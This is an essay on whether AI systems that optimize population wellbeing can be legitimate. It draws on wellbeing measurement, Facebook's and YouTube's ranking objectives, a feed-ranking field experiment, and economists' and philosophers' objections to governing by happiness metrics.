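# Legitimacy conditions for AI systems that optimize population wellbeing

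## What is an AI system that optimizes wellbeing, and does one exist?

A wellbeing optimizer is an AI system whose objective, the quantity its builders want it to maximize, is one or more measures of wellbeing across a population. Social media platforms have usually maximized something like clicks, viewing time or revenue. A wellbeing optimizer would instead maximize people's satisfaction with their own lives, or an index of health, income and friendship, and would keep changing what it does to people to raise that number.

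The idea of an AI system that optimizes wellbeing combines two older practices. Statistics offices have spent more than a decade asking people how their lives are going, and platforms have learned to adjust what each user sees in response to what users do. Combining them raises a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to exercise power over people, as distinct from exercising it well. How hard that question is depends on how the system works, so that comes first.

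### Asking people how their lives are going

A wellbeing indicator is a number meant to show how well people's lives are going. The most common one comes from a single survey question. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes guidelines for national statistics offices, recommends asking, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The words "these days" are meant to draw out a considered judgement instead of a passing mood. The OECD recommends putting the question near the start of a survey and never straight after items on health or household finances, which can influence the answer.

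The OECD reports that close to 90% of its member states collect life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked four wellbeing questions since April 2011, covering life satisfaction, whether people feel the things they do are worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before.

Statisticians then have to summarize the answers. The OECD asks them to publish the mean, some measure of spread, and the share of people who score 4 or below. These figures can change independently. For example, if a hundred people go from 8 to 9, the mean rises but the share scoring 4 or below stays the same. Statisticians can publish both figures, but an AI system that must rank its options needs a single figure or a rule for trading one against the other.

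Other indicators do not rely on asking people questions. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, list healthy life expectancy, household debt, volunteering and air quality among dozens of candidates, grouped under physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They also warn that some are ambiguous. For example, more people using a support service may mean that more people are struggling, or that help has become easier to get.

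### Reporting, appraising and steering

Governments use wellbeing data mostly to report on the state of a country. *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (Burger, Courchesne and colleagues, 2026) discusses this use, with life satisfaction as a headline measure of human progress. A bad figure on a dashboard may put pressure on a government, but someone still has to decide to act on it.

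In appraisal, officials estimate how much wellbeing each option would produce before they approve a policy. The usual unit is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. For example, a hypothetical befriending scheme that raised the average life satisfaction of 200 lonely people from 6.0 to 6.5 for two years would produce 200 WELLBYs.

Gain per person: 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5 points

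Total: 0.5 points × 200 people × 2 years = 200 WELLBYs

Raising 2,000 people's scores by a tenth of a point for one year would also yield 200. This equivalence assumes that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets out both assumptions for British officials. It also discounts later years, starting at 1.5% a year, which reduces the scheme's total to about 198.5. The scheme must also have caused the half-point gain. A simple comparison of scores before and after would include the effects of a good summer or a falling unemployment rate, so the Treasury puts most trust in randomized trials, though it knew of only a few that had measured wellbeing.

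British rules treat the result as advice. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, "does not set these objectives or make policy decisions". Officials may not reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold, and decision makers must also weigh risk, how the proposal affects different groups, and anything that is hard to price.

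The third use is steering, which makes a system a wellbeing optimizer. The indicator, or a proxy for it, becomes the system's objective. A predicted gain then triggers an action directly, perhaps thousands of times a day, and an official no longer reviews the number first unless someone deliberately keeps that review in place.

### The steering loop

Suppose a city council lets a wellbeing optimizer control the messages and offers in the app residents use to book services. The system would work in a loop of six steps.

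It begins with measurement. The council surveys 5,000 residents a year with the life satisfaction question.

The council next chooses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what it wants. A yearly survey of a few thousand people is too slow and covers too few people to guide a message to one resident on a given day. Writing about organisations that adopt AI, Ruan and colleagues argue that surveys are rigorous but costly, so anyone tracking fast change needs indicators that update in real time. Some already exist. *First-of-its-kind AI tool offers real-time measurement of national happiness* (Swansea University, 2024) describes GNH.Today, a tool built by an international team that produces daily readings of national happiness from openly available data. Our imaginary council settles for late bill payments, bookings at the sports hall and a mood rating inside the app.

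The council then sets the objective by writing down how these signals combine into one score. Telling the system only to avoid harm isn't enough, because it would still need a way to rank the remaining options. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a study of the algorithms that choose what people see online, observes that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true story to show.

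The system then acts, offering one resident debt advice, another a walking group and a third nothing. It records the bookings, payments and ratings that follow. Finally, it applies its update rule, the procedure for using new data to revise its predictions and therefore its next round of offers. Because this loop repeats, the system residents use in March may behave quite differently from the one the council approved in January.

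In its simplest form the objective is a sum:

J(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ × Δᵢₖ(a)

The system calculates the score J for each available action *a* and takes the action with the highest score. Each symbol represents a choice that someone made.

The set of possible actions *a* determines what the system can do to people, for example whether it can only send reminders or also decide who gets a council flat. The index *i* runs over persons, so its range determines whose lives count: registered users, all residents, or also children and people who will move in next year. The index *k* runs over indicators and determines which parts of a life count.

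The weight *wᵢₖ* sets how much a gain on indicator *k* counts when it goes to person *i*. Making every weight equal is also a choice. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes it as the classical utilitarian approach, in which every citizen and every point on the scale counts the same. Suppose the council can make one offer. A language course would raise Ana from 7 to 8, and debt advice would raise Ben from 3 to 3.8. With equal weights, Ana gets the offer. If gains to anyone below 5 count one and a half times, Ben's gain of 0.8 counts as 1.2 and he gets it, though no fact about either of them has changed. British appraisal already weights money in this way. Under the *Green Book* formula, a pound to a group on half the national median income counts for about two and a half pounds, and officials must show ministers the result with and without the weighting.

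The term *Δᵢₖ(a)* is the predicted change in indicator *k* for person *i* if the system takes action *a*. The prediction depends on a baseline and a time period, which few residents would think to check. This is also the term scientists are least able to estimate. Predicting who is badly off is much easier than predicting whom an action will help, and these may not be the same people. In unemployment insurance, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), how long someone is likely to stay out of work is in general unrelated to how much they gain from services. Rambjer (2025), studying an algorithm that sends jobseekers to programmes by their risk of unemployment, argues that even perfect forecasts of that risk may fail to produce the most benefit. There can be good moral reasons to help the worst-off first anyway, but a system that does so is following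 a different rule from the formula above.

Summing is also a choice, because it lets a gain in one place offset a loss in another. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards against this, and point to a chatbot benchmark that uses a geometric mean, which a very low score lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. For two indicators scored 9 and 1, the ordinary average is 5 and the geometric mean is 3.

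Their own proposal is the closest thing in the literature to a design for a wellbeing optimizer. They build a flourishing score F as a weighted sum of six dimensions, then give the AI system the objective R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output. As AI makes production abundant, they expect β to approach 1, so that flourishing dominates the objective. They make a serious case that AI systems already optimize something, and that a narrow target such as engagement does harm at scale even if nobody intends it. But they do not recommend deploying the system, and they have not calibrated the weights or run a field trial. They offer the framework as a way of judging AI systems, "not as a ready-made universal reward function", and leave the specification to democratic decision.

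### What exists in 2026

Different organizations already use parts of the loop. Online platforms have the most complete version because their ranking systems continuously act, observe and update. Facebook and YouTube have both added satisfaction or wellbeing signals to their ranking systems, but the companies control these systems and use the signals alongside commercial goals.

Among public services, the allocation of donor livers in Britain comes closest to the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation, sets out the scheme in its policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). For adults waiting for a planned transplant, allocation is based on "transplant benefit", which is how long a patient can expect to live with this particular liver minus how long they can expect to live without a transplant. This is a Δ in the strict sense, calculated over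 five years. But the indicator is survival, which is far easier to verify than satisfaction, and people are involved at every stage. A working unit set up in 2013 compared several ways of offering organs before recommending this one, patient groups discuss the principles at annual meetings, and the surgeon may refuse an offer. Clinicians and statisticians named in the policy re-estimated the score, and the new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. The score does not update automatically when new data arrive.

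A fully automated system acts on every prediction it makes, but the effect of a system that advises staff can depend on whether they use its predictions. In a randomized trial in Switzerland, researchers gave some employment service caseworkers a prediction of which programme would work best for each jobseeker. The predictions made no difference to what the caseworkers chose, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network that promotes randomized evaluations of social policy.

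Research on the full loop is under way, but it is mostly theoretical. The Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford lists how to "code for optimising wellbeing in algorithms" among its lines of work in its *Annual Report 26* (2026). *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Lomas and colleagues, 2023), from Delft University of Technology, sets out the main challenges of designing AI for wellbeing. Other work focuses on policy. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) offers a computable welfare index for governing automation, and *Rethinking EU AI policy* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying public subsidies for AI companies to measurable gains in happiness.

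No government is publicly known to run the whole loop, in which a system acts on the population to optimize a wellbeing indicator and updates itself, though one could exist without publicity. The public examples fall well short. The United Arab Emirates has had a Minister of Happiness whose national agenda included tools to gauge citizens' satisfaction, according to the World Governments Summit's *What are 5 Steps to Happier Citizens*, but those tools cover only measurement. In Britain, Chancellor Rachel Reeves told MPs in June 2026 that the new *Green Book* reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Yet on 3 December campaigners were still asking for basic measures. The World Wellbeing Movement's *Wellbeing and the 10 Year Plan* (2026) calls for a UK-wide wellbeing framework, a yearly statement to Parliament and a senior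 minister in charge.

As a tool of government, the wellbeing optimizer is still a proposal, though its parts already work separately. The weakest part is predicting how a given action will change a given person's satisfaction, which better data may improve. Better data won't settle whether anyone has the right to run the system. Lawyers, political philosophers and critics of government by numbers have made four demands of those who hold this kind of power.

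The first condition is authorization, which means the objective and its weights should trace back to a decision in which the people governed had an equal say. Whoever runs the system should also tell those people how it steers them and defend that openly. People must be able to contest the system, with a practical chance of changing the system itself as well as decisions in their own cases. Finally, there must be some things the system may never do to anyone, even if doing them would raise total wellbeing.

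## What happened when platforms made wellbeing a target?

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranks posts in its News Feed and gave its users' wellbeing as a reason. The company had most of the steering loop in place, with research, a proxy, an objective and a ranking system that ran automatically. Internal memos later reached the press, so outsiders can study this case in much more detail than they usually can with a commercial system.

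### From research to a points system

A month before the change, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the evidence on the company's behalf in *Hard Questions* and concluded that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, University of Michigan students assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those assigned to post or talk to friends on it. In another study, people who exchanged more messages and comments with others on Facebook came to feel better supported, less depressed and less lonely, and the gains were larger when they talked with close friends.

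In this evidence, people benefited from interacting one-on-one but not from broadcasting status updates. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. Some of the research was correlational, so the results may partly reflect lonely people sending fewer messages.

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) used public posts and a call with investors to reconstruct what Facebook did next. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, mentioned wellbeing three times when he announced the change, but he described the new goal for his product teams as "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). To find out what counted as meaningful, Facebook had for years asked a panel of thousands of people which content, on or off the platform, had meant most to them.

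A panel can't rate every post for every user, so Facebook needed predictions. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) describes scoring more than 1,000 posts for each of billions of users in real time, then combining the predictions for each post into a single score.

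According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of internal documents, Facebook measured its success in points. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted these scores for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that an angry-face reaction counted as much as five likes because Facebook took a reaction as a sign of greater emotional impact.

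These weights, like those in the formula for J, had large effects. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes scored 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and 4 significant comments scored 130, even if all four commenters were insulting each other.

Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and Metz, reporting for CNN Business on the same kind of internal documents, writes that the company decided to act fast. Zuckerberg did expect the change to reduce time on the site, and he told investors that related changes to video had already cut it by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But the new metric counted the same actions whose decline worried the company, so a rising score could mean that people were closer to their friends or only that they were commenting more.

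### What the points rewarded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking it or arguing about race. Peretti was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists agreed with him. They reported "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

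Political parties had noticed as well. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties had a reason to blame the algorithm, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. We can't tell from their testimony how much anger the change added, but it is better evidence that people who wanted attention worked out what the system rewarded and supplied more of it.

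The change partly worked as Facebook had hoped. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse, even though in tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users.

Staff then tried to repair the system, partly by targeting a component that boosted a post if the system expected people further down a chain of reshares to share it or comment on it. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false posts. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to Stepanov's notes of the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."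 The company had adopted the metric as a proxy for meaningful contact between people, and was now prepared to reject a fix for the harm the metric was doing in order to protect it. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to likely comments and shares on political posts.

The same thing happened when Facebook tried to use people's judgement more directly, by demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world". *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, reports that Facebook dropped the change because people then used the site less. It also explains that platforms test each change to a feed against slower measures such as daily active users and sessions per day. So even when a wellbeing signal is part of the objective, it may last only as long as it doesn't reduce use.

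### YouTube's satisfaction signals

YouTube, whose history Stray also traces, began with a different proxy. In the early 2010s Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, urged the company to maximize watch time instead of views. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute one. On this view, YouTube did not need to check watch time against what viewers thought. The company set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and in 2016 alone its engineers found around 150 small improvements that moved it closer to that goal.

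In 2015 YouTube began surveying people about whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations. Its owner, Google, acknowledged in 2019 that people who watch for longer aren't necessarily having a good experience. A paper by Google engineers that year described a recommender with two groups of objectives, engagement (such as clicks) and satisfaction (such as likes and ratings).

One episode supports the case for accepting a short-term loss. Three weeks after YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by half a percent, but after three months it had risen above its old level. A platform that judged the change after three weeks would have been wrong even about the effect on its own business.

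YouTube never claimed to be raising wellbeing, and people can be satisfied with a video without being satisfied with their lives. Someone might enjoy each of thirty videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. Stray points to research on television which found that people with poor control over their viewing watch more than they think is good for them. By 2020, neither company had published evidence that its changes made users' lives better.

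### What Meta reports now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still describes ranking as a service to the user. Its *Facebook Feed AI system* says the system predicts which posts people will find "most relevant and valuable" and gives about 500 of them a relevance score. The results Meta reports to investors are mostly about use. Meta's *2026* (2026) credits ranking improvements on Facebook with a 7% rise in views of unpaid feed and video posts. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, reported that video time on Facebook was up 9% in a year and that time on Instagram had grown by double digits. Li also described a ranking update that raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, and called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching".

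In 2018, by contrast, Zuckerberg treated a drop in passive video watching as progress, and Facebook's researchers later identified reshares as a main way toxic posts spread. Investor calls focus on what earns money, though, so these figures don't show what other signals Meta uses or how heavily it weights them.

Talk of improving people's lives has moved to newer products. On the same call, Zuckerberg promised personal AI agents that would work around the clock to help people "improve your life, your health, your relationships, your finances -- whatever you want". The last words leave the goal to the user. Earlier in the year, on a call transcribed by Meta (2026), Zuckerberg had hoped AI models would do the same for feeds by understanding what people care about instead of relying on statistical patterns of engagement. Instagram users can already write instructions for their recommendations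 in ordinary language. Yet when Zuckerberg described the progress of Meta's existing assistant, he cited a 60% rise in the number of people using it each day.

### Five other ways to rank a feed

Facebook never published an experiment on how its 2018 objective affected wellbeing. Independent researchers have since tested alternatives without needing the platforms' cooperation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) compared five ranking algorithms with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

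Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The server took the same half second for everyone, including the control group, so that differences in speed couldn't distort the comparison. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the sample. The researchers assigned them at random, with 2,729 in the control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 in each of the other groups.

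The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. An asterisk marks an effect that had less than a 5% chance of being at least that large if the algorithm made no difference.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Experience on platforms | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts and comments | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Raise constructive ones, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
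| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add news from reliable, politically varied outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Polarization here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The overall reduction is small, enough to move a person in the middle of the distribution past about one other person in a hundred. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, though this estimate is less certain than the one for the combined index. For comparison, Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year.

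The effects on time spent were mixed. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, an increase of roughly a tenth. So a platform's existing algorithm may not even be the best at holding attention.

People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether, in the previous two weeks, participants had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. An index combining the answers fell. In their abstract, the researchers call this an increase in negative experiences, although fewer good experiences would also lower the index. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, suggests that one reason may be that the algorithms never went through a cycle of user testing, and another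 that more news about the other party is "just kind of a downer". Adding news produced the largest fall in both polarization and experience. Anyone who put both in an objective would have to decide how much worse an experience to accept in exchange for less polarization.

The researchers found no detectable effect on wellbeing, which they measured with five statements from a World Health Organization questionnaire, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". The estimated effect was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.019, so the true figure probably lies between −0.04 and +0.03. That rules out a large effect but not one as small as the effect on polarization.

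Ranking may still affect wellbeing, since none of these algorithms was designed to raise it. Four aimed at polarization and the fifth at knowledge of the news, which it failed to improve. The extension also didn't change feeds on phones, and participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that changing a feed would do much for life satisfaction. Life satisfaction also depends on sleep, work and health, which a feed doesn't control, and six months of noticeably different posts left people feeling much as they had before.

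The experiment couldn't capture how creators adapt to a ranking change, which is what went wrong at Facebook. Polish parties rewrote their posts because the ranking had changed for everyone, and no politician will do that for a few thousand people with a browser extension. Stray and colleagues expect adaptation to help on a real platform, since creators would have a reason to be more constructive. It could, but Facebook also expected good results from the incentives it created in 2018.

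### Who agreed to this

An ethics board at the University of California, Berkeley, approved the experiment, and all participants gave informed consent. They could remove the extension, as thousands did, but they didn't know which ranking they had been given. Even here, the researchers chose the main target, polarization, without the participants' input.

When Facebook announced the change, Mosseri told users who wanted more from a favourite Page how to change a setting, but offered nothing to those who preferred the old ranking. Stray found no record that the company had consulted the people it meant to benefit. Panel members told Facebook what they had found meaningful, which is different from deciding that meaningful interaction should be the goal or that a comment should be worth thirty likes. Facebook had already drawn criticism for altering feeds without asking users in its emotional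 contagion experiment. Leaving Facebook was a poor alternative for users whose friends were all there.

Some outsiders did get a hearing, through access that most users lacked. Peretti could email a senior official, and in June 2018 Republican leaders met Facebook executives to complain about the changes.

Public authorities have since forced a change to the feed, but they did not choose its target. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a case in which US attorneys general alleged it had failed to protect teenagers. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that from this month, Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the United States will be able to switch to a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, argues that such feeds serve people badly. He says that engagement can drop by half without the algorithm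 and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). If that is right, many people value what the optimized feed gives them, and some teenagers who switch will like the result less. Teenagers who don't switch will still be using a feed whose objective Meta sets.

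## What are the political objections to governing by wellbeing measures, and does automation make them worse?

A government that tries to raise people's wellbeing can at least point to an election, unlike Mark Zuckerberg. Some economists think that raising wellbeing is the purpose of government. Other economists and philosophers have argued against this view since at least 2008. Both sides were mostly thinking of ministers and civil servants. Some of the objections become stronger when a machine replaces these officials, and a few become easier to answer.

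### The case for happiness as the goal

Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *A Happy Choice*, argue that people in the West have accepted for about 300 years that the state should try to make its population happier. They say the only dispute has been whether to aim at happiness directly or at stand-ins such as economic growth. They think life satisfaction surveys are now good enough for governments to aim at life satisfaction directly. The answers are cheap to collect and predict what people do next. For example, employees who report low job satisfaction are more likely to quit. The surveys also let each person decide what matters in their own life.

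Their method is to rank every possible policy by the extra happiness it produces per pound, then fund policies from the top of the list until the money runs out. The last policy to get funding sets a threshold, λ, which officials can use to test any new proposal:

extra happiness ÷ net cost > λ

Suppose the last scheme funded costs £500,000 and produces 200 WELLBYs, or £2,500 per WELLBY. A parenting course that costs £90,000 and produces 45 WELLBYs works out at £2,000 per WELLBY, so it passes.

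To make such calculations, the government would keep a public list of the best available estimates, and anyone who objects to an estimate would have to offer a better one. On the list that Frijters and colleagues propose, losing a job lowers a British worker's life satisfaction by 0.46 points, recovering from depression adds 0.71, and doubling household income adds only 0.14.

Critics find one argument for governing by wellbeing measures hard to answer. Every government has several aims and a limited budget, so it already trades hospitals against roads. According to *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021), it therefore needs an overarching criterion, and the population's wellbeing is the most reasonable one.

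### What the critics object to

Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, reject three assumptions they find in this programme: that policy should rest on facts about each factor's net effect on happiness, that experts should run wellbeing policy centrally, and that the only credible objections come from people who don't value happiness. Someone can value happiness highly and still think the public should help decide what it consists of.

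In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) criticize what they call the "social planner perspective", in which an analyst imagines a benevolent planner who stands outside society, adds up everyone's welfare and picks whatever makes the total largest. Economists are supposed to supply the facts and politicians the values. Fabian and colleagues argue that this division doesn't work for wellbeing, because analysts have to decide what wellbeing is before they can measure it.

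They also think the planner loses knowledge that only people on the ground have. Staff at a British anti-poverty charity warned that long questionnaires put off people in desperate need of help. Indigenous groups who worked with other researchers on a wellbeing measure stressed how good the recent fishing had been at local water holes, which a national survey is unlikely to ask about.

Fabian and colleagues would rather have the public, frontline staff and academics work out together what to measure and what to do, an approach they call the "citizen perspective". They admit that it is slow and costly, and that planning from the centre suits defence, national statistics and decisions too small to justify the effort. They also credit the planner's methods with exposing bad policy. For example, in a randomized trial, "Scared straight", a programme meant to frighten young offenders away from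 crime, made them more likely to offend.

In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), the economists Frey and Stutzer admit to euphoria about the progress of happiness research, but they still think that maximizing measured happiness is a mistake, partly because of the incentives it creates. Frey and Stutzer (2011) give the example of British unemployment figures in the 1980s. The headline number counted people claiming benefits, so it fell whenever the government restricted who could claim. All but one of the many changes lowered it. A government with a happiness target could similarly leave out prisoners or people with mental illness, or launch a new index if the old one gave disappointing results.

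Citizens can also have an incentive to misreport their wellbeing. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a scheme that sends money to unhappy regions, which would give residents a reason to report being unhappier than they are. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a national happiness index becomes a policy goal, nobody can trust it to reflect people's true happiness.

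Frey and Stutzer also object that maximizing happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations" that supply readings but don't decide anything. Stutzer argues that people value having a say as well as getting a good result. He cites an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, which researchers randomly assigned to choose development projects either through representatives or by a vote of all the villagers. Both methods led to similar projects, but people who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

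### Principles for an acceptable wellbeing policy

In *Be Happy*, Fabian and Pykett (2021) look for rules that would make wellbeing policy acceptable, starting with the ones that helped governments adopt nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Its defenders promise that it works, preserves freedom of choice, is something the government would defend in public, and helps people get what they themselves want.

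Wellbeing policy struggles to keep most of these promises. One prominent analysis explains only 14% of the variation in adults' life satisfaction and 3% of the variation in children's wellbeing. Making people happier may also differ from giving them what they want. When researchers offered people pairs of options, an average of 83% of choices matched the option the person expected to make them happier, but on some questions fewer than half did.

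Fabian and Pykett therefore propose three stricter principles. A policy should leave people with lasting skills (capacity), help them understand and use their own psychology instead of treating it as defective (empowerment), and have their conscious cooperation (participation). A course on managing emotions for all of a school's pupils could meet all three. The British government failed on the last two when it made some welfare payments conditional on attending positive psychology sessions, because claimants could not afford to refuse and the sessions implied that their attitude was keeping them out of work. Fabian and Pykett also want governments to let the public debate proposals based on life satisfaction data before acting on them.

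### What wellbeing economists reply

Frijters and colleagues concede that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that survey designers can easily manipulate the answers, but they think a measure can be useful long before it is perfect. Their model is the QALY, a year of life adjusted for the quality of a person's health, which Britain and other countries began using decades ago. Researchers challenged and improved it, and new health procedures must now be shown to be worthwhile. They answer the charge of technocracy by arguing that an open list of estimates is better than the gut feeling that otherwise prevails. They also suggest asking the public how much extra weight to give to people who are miserable.

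The Oxford economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve defends the measure itself. In the Financial Times' *Discord over use of happiness metrics to steer policy* (2024), he said researchers had studied the validity of self-reported wellbeing for over three decades and found it "pretty convincing".

Frey and Stutzer see no reason to expect dishonest answers to a wellbeing survey while nobody ties it to a specific policy goal. But they doubt that the measure would stay valid once a government was trying to raise it, and past surveys whose answers had no policy consequences can't show whether it would.

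### Experts deciding what counts

None of these critics had a wellbeing optimizer in mind, so how automation affects their objections is a matter of argument. The imaginary council with its booking app is a useful test case.

Automation could weaken the charge of technocracy. Officials can weigh a pensioner's loneliness against a teenager's anxiety without writing down how much each counts. An optimizer needs explicit weights to run, and an auditor can read them. The auditor can also test the system on ten thousand invented residents, changing only their age or postcode, to see who loses an offer, which is impossible with a civil servant.

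Although the formula for J fits on one line, its predictions may come from a model that an auditor can test but not read. A written objective also helps the public only if they can see it, and they learned about Facebook's points system through a leak.

Exempting small decisions from public involvement can also mean that the public is never consulted on a large one. Each message the council's app sends is too trivial for a citizens' assembly, so a council that judged the system message by message would never ask anyone about the objective behind all of them.

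### Weak evidence and rigged figures

Automation may also produce better evidence. Stutzer complains that most research on what makes people happy is correlational. A system that sends thousands of offers can withhold some at random and compare the results, which would soon show what affects bookings and bill payments.

Changes in life satisfaction are much harder to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an average gain of 0.1 takes about 6,300 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. The council surveys only 5,000 people a year, so the system would mostly learn how to move the proxies.

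Automation makes the problem of manipulation worse. Frey and Stutzer feared that governments would rig the figures on purpose. An optimizer can distort them without anyone intending it, because it keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not that helps people. Suppose 1,000 residents rate their mood in the app, 800 of them at 7 and 200 at 3. The average is 6.2. If the system's cheerful messages annoy half of the unhappy residents so much that they delete the app, the average rises to 6.56. Nobody feels any better, but the average has risen by more than three quarters of the 0.46 points that Frijters and colleagues attach to losing a job.

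As a partial remedy, Frey and Stutzer suggest having a body independent of government collect the data, much as central banks are independent. For an optimizer, that would mean keeping the yearly survey out of the objective and using it only as a check. The check would stop working if staff kept adjusting the system until the survey results improved. Automation might make deliberate rigging slightly easier to catch, since changing a definition would mean changing code, which can leave a dated record.

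Individual targeting also gives people more reason to misreport. In a regional survey of 5,000 people, someone who answers 3 instead of 7 moves the average by less than a thousandth of a point, but in the app the same false answer could decide whether that person gets an offer. The council could avoid this by relying on behaviour that is harder to fake, such as late bill payments, but then it would no longer be using people's own reports of their wellbeing.

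### Citizens as sources of data

Frijters and colleagues defend life satisfaction partly because it puts individuals at the top of "the judgement tree". They also suggest that deep learning could supplement surveys by extracting wellbeing data from sources such as Facebook. If an optimizer relied on such data, their democratic defence would be much weaker, because a model would be rating residents' lives from their late bills and gym bookings, perhaps without their knowledge. This would also strengthen the objection that governing by wellbeing measures reduces citizens to "metric stations".

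Automation could also help officials listen to the public. When Britain's Office for National Statistics consulted people in 2010–11 on what to measure, they could write in what wellbeing meant to them. Fabian and colleagues report that these written answers went almost entirely unused, while the tick-box data shaped the results. Language models can now sort thousands of written answers, so officials could no longer cite cost as a reason to ignore them. But having a model summarize their comments doesn't give people a vote, and the Indonesian villagers valued voting even though it made little difference to which projects they got.

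### What debate and discretion used to stop

Stutzer thinks wellbeing research is safer as one of many inputs to policy, because a mistaken finding then has to survive political debate before it affects anyone. Automation strengthens this objection most, because it can remove that debate. Two studies of the 1972 reform that kept British pupils in school longer reached opposite conclusions about its effect on life satisfaction. Frijters and colleagues' list uses the negative one, a loss of 0.03 points for each extra year. A minister would weigh that figure against the other purposes of schooling, but an optimizer that controlled college places would count every extra year as a loss and offer fewer places. A system should therefore be able to take fewer actions when its estimates face less debate before it acts on them.

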